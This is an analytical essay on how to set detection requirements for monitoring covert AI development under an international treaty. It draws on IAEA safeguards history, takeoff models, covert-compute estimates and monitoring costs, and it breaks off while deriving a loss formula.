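# Minimax regret and robust decision methods for setting detection requirements in AI treaties

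## What a detection requirement is, and why AI makes it hard to set

A detection requirement states what size of violation a treaty's monitoring must catch, with what probability, and how quickly. Any treaty that limits the development of artificial intelligence would need one, because a government could sign and then carry on in secret. How strict the requirement should be depends on how much a covert project (AI development that a state hides in breach of a treaty) could gain before anyone noticed, and researchers who model the growth of AI capability disagree about that by large factors. Decision theorists have several methods for choosing when the parties cannot agree on probabilities. Minimax regret, robust decision making and info-gap analysis fit this problem best, and the natural comparisons are two older rules, one based on the worst case and the other on the average.

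Nuclear negotiators met the same difficulty in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would need on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI limits, that neither number came from the science. Each was a political judgment about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept, and each side knew that inspections were a chance to spy. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so the gap in numbers was not the only reason the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed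 intrusive checking.

The science narrowed the argument. Seismologists knew that a cheater could muffle an explosion by setting it off inside a large enough underground cavity. How much this mattered depended on guesses about geology, construction and the other traces that the work would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the guesses that favoured the cheater, supporters emphasised how hard the trick would be, and both had physical grounds for their position. Physics could not settle how much a missed test would benefit the cheater or harm everyone else. Anyone who proposes a number of inspections is making a judgment about that, even if they don't state it.

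### The parts of the requirement

"Seven inspections a year" fixes the monitors' effort. A detection requirement fixes the result, and the clearest working example comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in Vienna that checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Its model agreement of 1970 gives the aim of these checks, which the agency calls safeguards, as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. Neither phrase has a number in it. In a booklet for general readers, IAEA (1983) lists four figures that inspectors need before they can plan anything:

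- the significant quantity, which is the size of diversion that they must be able to catch;
- the detection time, which is how long they may take to catch it;
- the detection probability;
- the false-alarm probability, which is the chance that they wrongly conclude that a state has cheated.

The miss probability *m* is the chance that a violation of the stated size is not caught in time. It is easier to calculate with than the detection probability and equals one minus it, so a detection probability of 90% means *m* = 0.1.

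None of these figures means much alone. Inspectors who have a 90% chance of catching a diversion within a year may have almost no chance of catching it within a month. They can also lower the miss probability by treating weaker evidence as proof, but then they accuse more innocent states, which the false-alarm figure is meant to limit. Limiting false accusations also matters politically, because governments that have seen several will be slow to act on a true one.

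### How the IAEA chose its numbers

The model agreement left the figures open, and the job of filling them in went to a panel of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) describes how the group worked on the problem for several years and submitted its estimates in 1977. The group called them provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, expressly not requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms. The IAEA acknowledged that such values cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms and depend partly on policy.

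The table sets the quantities and conversion times in the IAEA's booklet beside the timeliness goals that Cochran quotes from the agency's later glossary.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into metal bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days, if already metal | 1 month |
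| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | about 1 year | 1 year |

The sizes go back to a 1967 United Nations estimate of how much material a state would need for a single bomb, including manufacturing losses. To set the times, the advisers asked how fast a state could turn each material into bomb parts if it had everything else ready and tested, and proposed that detection should take about as long, to within a factor of three.

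The agency aimed for a 90 to 95% chance of detection and less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. It can calculate figures like these because it checks material by random sampling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a store holds 100 fuel items and that a state would have to replace ten of them with dummies to gather one significant quantity. An inspector who picks 20 items at random, and who always recognizes a dummy, has about a 9.5% chance of picking none of the ten dummies. The detection probability is then just over 90%, and if the treaty's parties want 95%, the inspector must sample more items.

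The IAEA justified the 90 percent level as high enough to deter a state from diverting material and to reassure everyone else. It conceded that it could not know how a state perceived the risk or what penalty would follow, and that how much assurance would satisfy the world was a matter of judgement. The percentages covered only the accounting of materials. The agency had no method of calculating an overall detection probability for a plant that also had cameras and seals, as most did.

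Feasibility also shaped the targets. A plant that handles powders and solutions has to stop work and clean out its equipment to take a full inventory, which often takes longer than the seven to ten days in which a state could convert the metal. Inspectors could therefore expect at most four such inventories a year, and most operators objected to more than one or two. Measurement error was around 1% of the material, which in a large plant can exceed a significant quantity. The agency accepted a goal of up to five significant quantities in a few plants that handled low-enriched uranium. In 1981 it carried out only about 54% of the routine inspection effort it had agreed with states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

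Cochran criticizes both the quantities and the times. He and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American advocacy group, had argued that the significant quantities for weapon-usable material were about eight times too large, since a skilled designer needs far less than the IAEA assumes. He accepts the estimate of seven to ten days for metal. By his reconstruction, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Inspectors could therefore meet a one-month goal and still find the bomb parts finished. He argues that even a ten-day goal would fail, because the agency's staff would not have time to write a report to its governing board, let alone diplomats to stop the cheater. The IAEA had based its goal on how long the cheater's work takes and left out the time other states need to respond. Cochran would ban states without nuclear weapons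 from holding such material. More generally, when no achievable monitoring gives warning in time, a treaty can ban an earlier step.

The figures have barely changed since. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium rather than the IAEA's 8 kg because it assumes a different adversary. If the IAEA halved its figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so any proposal to change the figure becomes a budget dispute among its member states.

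Past arms control treaties do not seem to offer AI negotiators a settled rule for matching the strictness of verification to the danger of the weapon. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of inspection mechanisms and the depth of access. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than treaties on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored under 19, while the Open Skies treaty, which allowed observation flights, scored 36, more than the high-risk average. Wan and colleagues think the politics of each negotiation explains these outliers better than the danger of the weapons. The scores depend on weights they chose themselves, and measure a treaty's verification provisions rather than the chance of catching a cheat.

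### From plutonium to computing power

The usual proposal for AI is to monitor computing power. Developers create a frontier model in a training run, a long computation on thousands of specialised chips. A run of that size needs buildings, electricity and a supply of chips, which outsiders might be able to see. Daley's test case is an imagined agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation. A state could cheat by carrying out an undeclared run in a known data centre, or by using undeclared chips, either gathered in a hidden data centre or scattered over many small sites.

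*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six layers of monitoring that could address both. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do. Network taps could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could measure physical traces such as power use. The other three layers depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues hold that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance without the others. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. Until research advances a good deal, a determined state could probably get round the chip, network and sensor layers. It is also unclear how effective the layers that depend on people would be.

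Each part of the IAEA's scheme is harder to fill in for AI, starting with size. Eight kilograms of plutonium could make a bomb in 1977 and still can. A threshold in chips or computation has no such fixed basis, because better training methods let developers get more capability from the same computation. A run that complied with the limit could come to produce what the limit was meant to prevent. Daley adds that newer models also gain abilities from the computing they do when they answer a question, without a new training run. He defends monitoring training compute, but only for the near term.

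Cochran's objection applies even more strongly to the time allowed for detection. For AI, the equivalent of the conversion time is the time from the start of a covert project until other states can no longer do anything useful about it. As Daley puts it, inspectors who discover a forbidden run after the state has trained the model and copied it have information but no warning. The length of that window depends on how fast AI capability would then grow, and the models differ on this.

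Detection probability would be harder to set for AI than it was for the IAEA, whose inspectors sampled from a list of items that the state had declared. No such list exists for hidden data centres. The IAEA had no way of its own to find hidden sites in 1983 either, because its inspectors had no right to search a country for unreported facilities, and it relied on national intelligence services to notice them. False alarms would also be a worse problem for AI monitors. A cluster of chips may lawfully serve commercial products one week and a military programme the next, so much of the suspicious activity that monitors pick up will have an innocent explanation that the owner does not want to give.

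### Where the talks stand

Governments have not got as far as these questions. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in late September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to China's commerce ministry, officials had held a first exchange on AI shortly before that agreement, during the regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

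The agenda has stayed modest. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims were to prevent misunderstandings, exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and let each side alert the other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi spoke more generally, saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account as relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

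As far as the public record shows, no agreement between states has set a detection requirement for AI. The Shenzhen understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding covers the use of AI in war but does not limit its development, and the incident channel depends on a government choosing to report its own problems. Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

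### Deep uncertainty

To set a detection requirement, negotiators would want to know the chance that a state attempts a covert project, the chance that monitoring misses it, and the harm a missed project would cause. An insurer pricing fire cover has figures of this sort. The insurer faces ordinary risk, because the frequency of past fires in thousands of similar houses over decades gives a probability that most people in the trade would accept. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. Disagreement alone is enough to create deep uncertainty, because if two governments have confident but conflicting forecasts, negotiators have no common probability to work from.

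The first of the three, attempts, cannot be counted, because no treaty limits AI development yet. Records from other treaties are of limited help because they contain only the violations that somebody noticed, so a clean record can mean either that nobody cheated or that monitors missed the cheating. In 1983 the IAEA wrote that Iraq had been complying with its safeguards obligations when Israel bombed its nuclear research centre in 1981. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned how far Iraq had gone with a secret weapons programme, and Cochran recounts that this led the agency to seek wider inspection powers.

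The chance of a miss is, or could become, partly a matter of ordinary risk. Teams could play the evader against real monitoring equipment and count how often they get through, and Daley wants governments and laboratories to begin such exercises before they harden their treaty positions. The results would hold for the methods the teams tried, but a real evader studies the monitoring before choosing a method, so the exercises would probably underestimate the chance of a miss.

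Harm is the hardest of the three to estimate. It depends on which takeoff model is true, that is, which model of how fast AI capability grows once AI does much of the research on AI. The world will go through that transition at most once, so there are no similar cases from which to estimate a frequency. Averaging experts' probabilities is fine for one's own planning, but a treaty would require rival governments to accept the same averages, knowing that a higher figure would mean more inspectors on their own soil.

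The alternative is to choose a requirement with an eye to how it would turn out under each model. Decision theorists call one complete way that the unknown facts could be a state of the world, and here that mainly means one takeoff model being true. The loss is what a requirement costs in a given state, counting both the expense of monitoring and the harm from projects that it misses. Five approaches are candidates:

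- Under the worst-case rule, a negotiator chooses the requirement whose loss is smallest in its worst state of the world.
- Under the expected-value rule, she gives each state a probability and chooses the requirement with the smallest average loss.
- Under minimax regret, she works out how much worse each requirement does in each state than the best requirement for that state, and chooses the one whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest.
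- In robust decision making, a procedure from the American research institute RAND, analysts run each requirement through many simulated futures to find where it fails.
- In info-gap analysis, the negotiator begins with a best estimate and chooses the requirement that tolerates the largest error in it while still meeting a stated minimum.

Nobody seems to have published a study that applies any of the five to a detection requirement for AI, though a thorough search might still find one. The closest work does not choose a requirement. Baker and colleagues separate whether a state obeyed a technical rule from whether the rule serves its purpose, and they concentrate on checking obedience. Daley asks how large an undeclared run monitors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly, and regards the answer as a political settlement that technical evidence can constrain but not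 determine.

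## What takeoff models say a hidden AI project could gain

Takeoff models disagree mainly about what would hold AI research back once AI systems do most of it. Some modellers think very little would, because better AI finds better training methods, those methods produce better AI, and the cycle speeds up without new chips. Others expect AI researchers to run short of computing power to test their ideas. A third group expects gains to arrive at the pace of the wider economy, through sales, investment and new factories. A covert project would have few chips and nothing it could openly sell, so its potential gains depend heavily on which view is right.

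### Software progress that feeds on itself

By a common estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. Once AI can do the research behind these algorithms, each improvement also supplies more or better researchers. In Eth and Davidson's 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, whether progress then speeds up or fades depends on the return to software research, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and effort rises in step with efficiency, each doubling comes sooner than the last when the return is above one, and takes longer when it is below one.

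The latest attempt to measure the loop comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Capability in their calculation means the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds one:

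- the return to research, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year;
- the proportional rise in research effort that one more index point brings, which nobody has measured well;
- the index points that developers gain from better algorithms, about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency (a rise of one unit on the natural logarithmic scale).

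With the first and last numbers filled in, the middle one has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per index point. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues took the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released in February 2025, and its later Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic engineers surveyed in 2026 said AI had made them about four times as productive, which comes to about 9% per point. The product is then about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure, which is the engineers' rating of themselves, is very likely too high.

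This does not settle the matter, because the result is sensitive to disputed numbers. Published estimates of software progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If progress is tenfold and research effort still triples, the same formula gives a return to research of about 2.1 and a threshold of roughly 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. Research effort may be growing faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a July note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the authors called the calibration "very loose" and said that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The gain per point has also probably been rising.

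Forecasters who take this possibility seriously disagree about when it would happen. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without help. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios of AI development, published one in which superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at almost everything, would arrive in 2030 if there were no treaty. Forecasts in an August 2025 METR survey were more cautious. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (chips and better algorithms combined) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave an 8% chance.

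### Progress limited by computing power

Developers find out whether an algorithm works by running experiments, and experiments take chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If automated researchers need as many experiments per discovery as human researchers do, adding a million of them would mostly lengthen the queue for chips. Cunningham and colleagues list other scarce inputs with a similar effect, including the chips that run the automated researchers, good training data, and human judgment about which ideas are worth trying.

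A loop can also start and then stall. Suppose, as an invented example, that the cost of training splits evenly between two processes and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve, and further progress would depend on improving the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect something like it because AI should help most where results are easy to check, such as making software run faster, and least where results are hard to check, such as designing a new architecture.

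The most direct evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of the main training stage improves about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of about 98-fold and 8-fold. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether more research labour can make up for fewer experiments, but their results were inconclusive. So a shortage of compute could plausibly slow algorithmic progress, but nobody knows by how much.

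Growth in computing power could slow in any case. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and neither power supplies nor investors can support that rate indefinitely. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Slow gains through the ordinary economy

Some people expect capable AI but no sudden jump. The essay *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* ("RSI" is short for recursive self-improvement) explains how this could happen. Today's methods may soon produce AI that can do most kinds of thinking but learns new things slowly. Such systems, arriving around 2028 to 2032, might have no great advantage over human scientists at inventing something better. Possibly nothing fundamentally new would appear until the 2040s, when factories and chip plants that the AI had helped to build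 would speed up research. The essay also allows that someone could invent a fast-learning system at any time, and that it would then spread quickly across existing chips.

Economic data fit the slow view better than the benchmarks do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The slow view also has a feedback loop, in which AI raises output, higher output pays for chips and data, and these improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory but leave it out of their calibration because they expect it to work more slowly.

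A covert project would be largely outside that loop. It could not sell its models, collect data from millions of customers or raise money from investors, although a government could fund it. If most of the gains from AI come through the economy, a covert project would gain little.

### How large a covert project could be

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate the size of a covert project. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* reported on 9 July 2026, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, account for the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit.

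The day after the release, the group published a list of open questions, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, and a reader quoted the group's estimate for hidden chips in the discussion underneath. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts an equally competent diversion effort a year before the deal. China could then hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) when the deal begins, without the United States having unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100e (one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). One reply noted that this median is "before accounting for detection", so it does not account for the chance that monitors find the project later.

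Members of the group have said that the scenario assumes about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, of which the median project would have about 0.75%. The project's estimated size assumes competent American monitoring. Weaker monitoring would let a larger project through, so negotiators cannot treat the size of the violation as fixed when they choose the monitoring.

Scott Alexander, who helped to write the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the group thinks so little could stay hidden. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. Most existing chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, each drawing as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records would help to trace the rest. He puts the traceable share at 98.5%. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, put the share in large data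 centres that governments could declare at roughly 99%. They add that a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of computing power was smuggled into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, less than half of the smuggled computing power has been publicly documented.

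The smuggling figures could overstate or understate what a government could hide under a treaty. A treaty would have joint inspectors and an agreed inventory, which export controls lack. But a government evading a treaty would have much greater resources than the smugglers, who were not trying to gather their chips into one secret project. The Epoch figures do show that a stock of the size in the *Plan A* estimate is plausible, since a covert project of 1.5 million H100e would need only a little over twice the computing power that smugglers have probably already moved.

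In replies to readers, members of the AI Futures Project also estimated a chance of around 10% that, in their scenario, a covert project develops AI better than top human experts before 2040 without anyone detecting it. They put the chance that the deal would have collapsed or badly weakened by then at around 50%. Both estimates are judgments based on the group's own models, and the group says its members had differing intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

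Several readers doubted that chips are the right thing to count. One pointed out that a human brain may do the equivalent of about one petaflop (a million billion operations) per second, and that 1.5 million H100e could do 1.5 to 6 million times as much, so a project that found a brain-like algorithm would have ample computing power for superintelligence. The reply was that algorithms can spread to a covert project but computing power cannot, so the plan lets lawful computing power grow and tightly restricts new algorithms. The reader asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the restricted algorithms. The group's answer elsewhere is that such large jumps, made with far less than frontier computing power, have been rare. That is a fair reading of the record so far, but human researchers did all the searching in those years.

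### How much slower a small project would run

The follow-up post to *Plan A* gives a rule for estimating how much time a project would lose from a shortage of chips. With a tenth of the computing power for research, the intelligence explosion (the period of very rapid AI progress once AI does the research) would go six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

If the rule held over two successive tenfold cuts, a project with a hundredth of the computing power would run 6 × 6 = 36 times slower. Squaring the ends of the interval gives a range of about 12 to 64. In general, a project with 1/*k* of the computing power runs about *k*^0.78 times slower, so speed falls less than in proportion to computing power. A proportional fall would make the project with a hundredth of the computing power 100 times slower.

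A hundredth of the world's chips is more than a hundredth of the leading developer's. Members of the AI Futures Project have said that a covert project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading companies had before the deal. By the same formula, it would be about 14 times slower, with a range of 6 to 22. Alexander writes that the group expects a hidden project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to give lasting dominance over rivals. He describes the transition as taking a year or two without controls. A project about 14 times slower would take roughly 14 to 28 years, which is consistent with the group's estimate.

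All of these figures extend the rule beyond the evidence for it. The group estimated the effect of one tenfold cut and says that most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. A second tenfold cut might not have the same effect as the first. Below some size, a cluster can't run certain experiments at all, so the project has to stop working on some kinds of idea instead of slowing down smoothly.

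Two formulas in the appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper show how much a covert project's disadvantage could depend on the way algorithms and compute combine. In the usual model, effective training power is the product of algorithm quality *A* and training compute *T*. In the extreme alternative, it is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, so better algorithms don't help without enough chips to exploit them. As an invented example, suppose a lawful developer and a covert project both have algorithms of quality 100, but the lawful developer has 100 units of compute and the covert project has 1. The lawful developer is then 100 times ahead in the usual model and 10,000 times ahead in the extreme one.

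An important reservation about the second formula is that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale simply because they had more chips every year and looked for ways to use them. A project short of chips would look for algorithms that need fewer, and might find them. The follow-up post to *Plan A* calls for research into this, since algorithms that work only at large scale would help lawful projects but not covert ones.

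Other things would make a covert project faster than the rule implies. It would not have to do all its own research, because Plan A would make the lawful companies' research public. It might also steal a finished model or train its own on a lawful model's answers, and the group names both as open problems. However, a project with too few chips might never get its feedback loop above the threshold, in which case "36 times slower" would understate its disadvantage.

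### Speed relative to the lawful projects

A covert project gains an advantage only if it gets ahead of other developers, and the treaty slows them too. Suppose developers in an open race would need one year from the start of the treaty to reach some dangerous capability, and the treaty stretches this to ten years for everyone who obeys it. A covert project 36 times slower than the open race would take 36 years, arriving 26 years after the lawful projects. One that was 14 times slower would arrive four years after them. But if the slowdown were only 6.4 times, the low end of the range for a project with a thirtieth of the computing power, the covert project would arrive between three and four years ahead. The AI Futures Project's range therefore includes both covert projects that gain no lead and ones that gain a substantial lead.

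A stricter treaty makes the same hidden project more dangerous. In Plan A, lawful developers would stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts and spend the following years on safety research, while a covert project would keep going. Under a complete halt, lawful developers make no progress, so any project that keeps working undetected eventually gets ahead, however few chips it has. Parties that want a halt would therefore need to catch smaller projects than parties that want a managed slowdown.

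Letting lawful computing power grow has the opposite effect, because it makes the covert project smaller by comparison. Tom Davidson objects that it also builds up "dry tinder", large numbers of chips that a government could turn to unrestricted research if the treaty broke down. A version of Plan A that capped chips instead would leave fewer chips for a government to seize and, the group concedes, would be easier to enforce, but the hidden chips would be a larger fraction of the total.

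A covert project could also get ahead without becoming dominant. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with rapid gains in tasks that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, and slow gains elsewhere. A project that accelerated this way might gain a serious advantage in breaking into computer systems, for example, but that alone would not give it economic or military dominance. A small stock of chips would also limit how many copies of its AI the project could run.

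### Three states of the world

We can reduce these disagreements to three states of the world, each defined by what limits AI progress. The table assumes the illustrative treaty above, in which an open race would take one year and lawful projects take ten. It also assumes a covert project with a thirtieth of the leading developers' earlier computing power. The twofold slowdown for each tenfold cut in chips in the software-feedback state is invented. The sixfold figure in the compute-limited state comes from the AI Futures Project.

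| State of the world | What limits AI progress | Time the covert project needs | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | Investment, factories and the spread of AI through the economy | No quick route exists, with or without a treaty | Negligible |
| Compute-limited | Chips for experiments and training | About 14 years, with a range of 6 to 22 | Limited: probably behind the lawful projects, at best a few years ahead, perhaps with an advantage in particular fields |
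| Software feedback | Very little, once AI does the research | About 3 years | A lead of about seven years, which could become a decisive advantage |

The AI Futures Project belongs in the middle row, although its forecast of takeoff in an open race is among the fastest. A covert project's gains depend on how sharply progress slows when chips are scarce, so someone can expect a very fast takeoff in an open race and still think a small project would progress slowly. The software-feedback state requires a loop that both sustains itself and needs few chips. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate suggests that the loop doesn't sustain itself yet, but a treaty signed in the next few years would have to last through the period when this might change. A sudden discovery of a far more efficient algorithm would also put the world in the software-feedback state.

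The time available for detection varies as much as the gain does. If monitors take two years to find the project in the table, it will have used about a seventh of the time it needs in the compute-limited state and about 70% in the software-feedback state. In the slow-growth state, two years makes little difference. To compare requirements across the three states, a negotiator would convert each gain into stakes, meaning the chance that a country attempts a covert project times the loss if monitors miss it.

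## The trade-off as a formula, with the worst-case and expected-value answers

High stakes are a reason to monitor strictly, but strict monitoring takes money, lets foreigners into sensitive sites, puts secrets at risk and produces false accusations. A negotiator has to decide when the drawbacks of reducing the miss probability further outweigh the harm prevented.

### What stricter detection costs

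The AI Futures Project expects the equipment to be cheap. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, project member Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that developing and making the first monitoring hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars. After that, each new data centre might cost 0.1% to 1% more, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site. He said these estimates were uncertain. The blogger Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project itself concedes that many of the essential systems don't exist yet.

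Engineers outside the project have similar numbers in mind. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya, of the American nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets a design target for monitoring equipment of less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya expects governments and companies to reject equipment that costs 10% or more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device that records fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, and estimates that a demonstration version would cost only about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

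Delay could cost more than the equipment. Kokotajlo said that if governments wanted a deal before the hardware was ready, inspectors could go to every data centre and check by hand that the chips were off. They could do that today, but the chips would earn nothing until engineers had built monitored sites, which he thinks would take 6 to 18 months in a crash programme. *The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on where to build data centres, estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million, over 5% of its total value. The report is about delays from slow permits and grid connections, but a site left idle by a treaty would also lose revenue. At that rate, a ten-week delay would cost roughly as much as the top of Kokotajlo's range for monitoring hardware.

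Preparation would avoid much of this. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and that early research would reduce the cost and the security worries. The same detection requirement could therefore cost governments far less if they started work years ahead than if they rushed.

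Intrusion is harder to quantify. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of catching violations by how much cooperation they need. A government can study satellite images, customs records and bank transfers without asking anyone. But a cheater could put its data centre underground, pump the heat into a lake, buy through shell companies and keep the staff small. Inspectors would then need to enter data centres, chip factories and AI companies, or have chips report their own location and use. Wasil and colleagues expect objections over privacy and sovereignty, especially where governments already distrust each other.

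An inspector with enough access to rule out cheating may also have enough to steal secrets. Cankaya assumes that the inspecting state will try to take the other side's models, code and training data. In his design, confidential data never leaves the building. The inspecting side receives only cryptographic fingerprints of what the chips did. It can then demand that randomly chosen pieces of work be rechecked inside a sealed computer system that reveals only an agreed answer. Friedman doubts that such arrangements can remove the need for trust, since each side still depends on the other not to use inspections for spying.

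Kokotajlo would avoid the problem by having companies publish nearly all their research. Outsiders could then see a forbidden project at a declared site almost at once, while monthly audits would leave a cheater a month between visits. He thinks publishing would give away little because Chinese intelligence has probably penetrated the American AI companies already. He calls this an assumption, though it may be right. A company that believes it still has secrets will count publishing them as a full loss.

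False accusations become a serious problem when monitors check a great deal of work. Cankaya expects them to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If they screened one million, and innocent faults caused a mismatch once in every million checks (an invented rate), they would average one unexplained alarm a day. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as cheating, and that cheaters would feel safe if everyone blamed mismatches on faults. He wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and agree beforehand on how to investigate them.

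The cost estimates above are for one package of monitoring, mostly at declared sites. Negotiators would also need to know how much it costs to raise the chance of detection from 90% to 99%, including at hidden sites, and none of the estimates covers that. For now, anyone who wants to compare requirements has to assume a cost curve.

### Building the formula

If inspectors check at random, their chance of missing a violation falls exponentially with the number of checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state hides one forbidden job among every 10,000 it runs in a declared data centre, and that inspectors recheck jobs at random and always recognise a forbidden one. After 10,000 checks, they have about a 37% chance of having found nothing. After 20,000 the chance is about 14%, and after 46,000 it is about 1%. Each extra 10,000 checks divides the chance of a miss by about 2.7, the constant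 *e*. A random search of a country for a hidden site would follow the same pattern.

We can therefore define one unit of cost as whatever it takes to divide the miss probability by 2.7, including intrusion, exposed secrets and false accusations as well as money. Reaching a miss probability of *m* then costs −ln(*m*) units, where ln is the natural logarithm. A miss probability of 37% costs 1 unit, 10% costs 2.3 units and 1% costs 4.6 units.

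The other part of the loss is the expected harm from projects that monitors miss. This is the stakes *A*, in the same units, times *m*. Adding the two parts gives

loss = −ln(*m*) + *A* × *m*

As an invented example, suppose one unit is worth $10 billion to a government. The government sees a 10% chance that a rival will attempt a covert project, and it expects a missed project to do $20 trillion of harm. Without monitoring, the expected harm is $2 trillion, so *A* is 200. If a missed project would do only $200 billion of harm, *A* is 2.

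To find the best miss probability, consider lowering *m* by a tiny amount. The monitoring cost rises by 1/*m* times that amount, and the expected harm falls by *A* times that amount. While *m* is above 1/*A*, the harm avoided is larger and stricter monitoring is worth buying. Below 1/*A*, the extra cost is larger. The best miss probability is therefore 1/*A*, and putting this into the formula gives the smallest possible loss:

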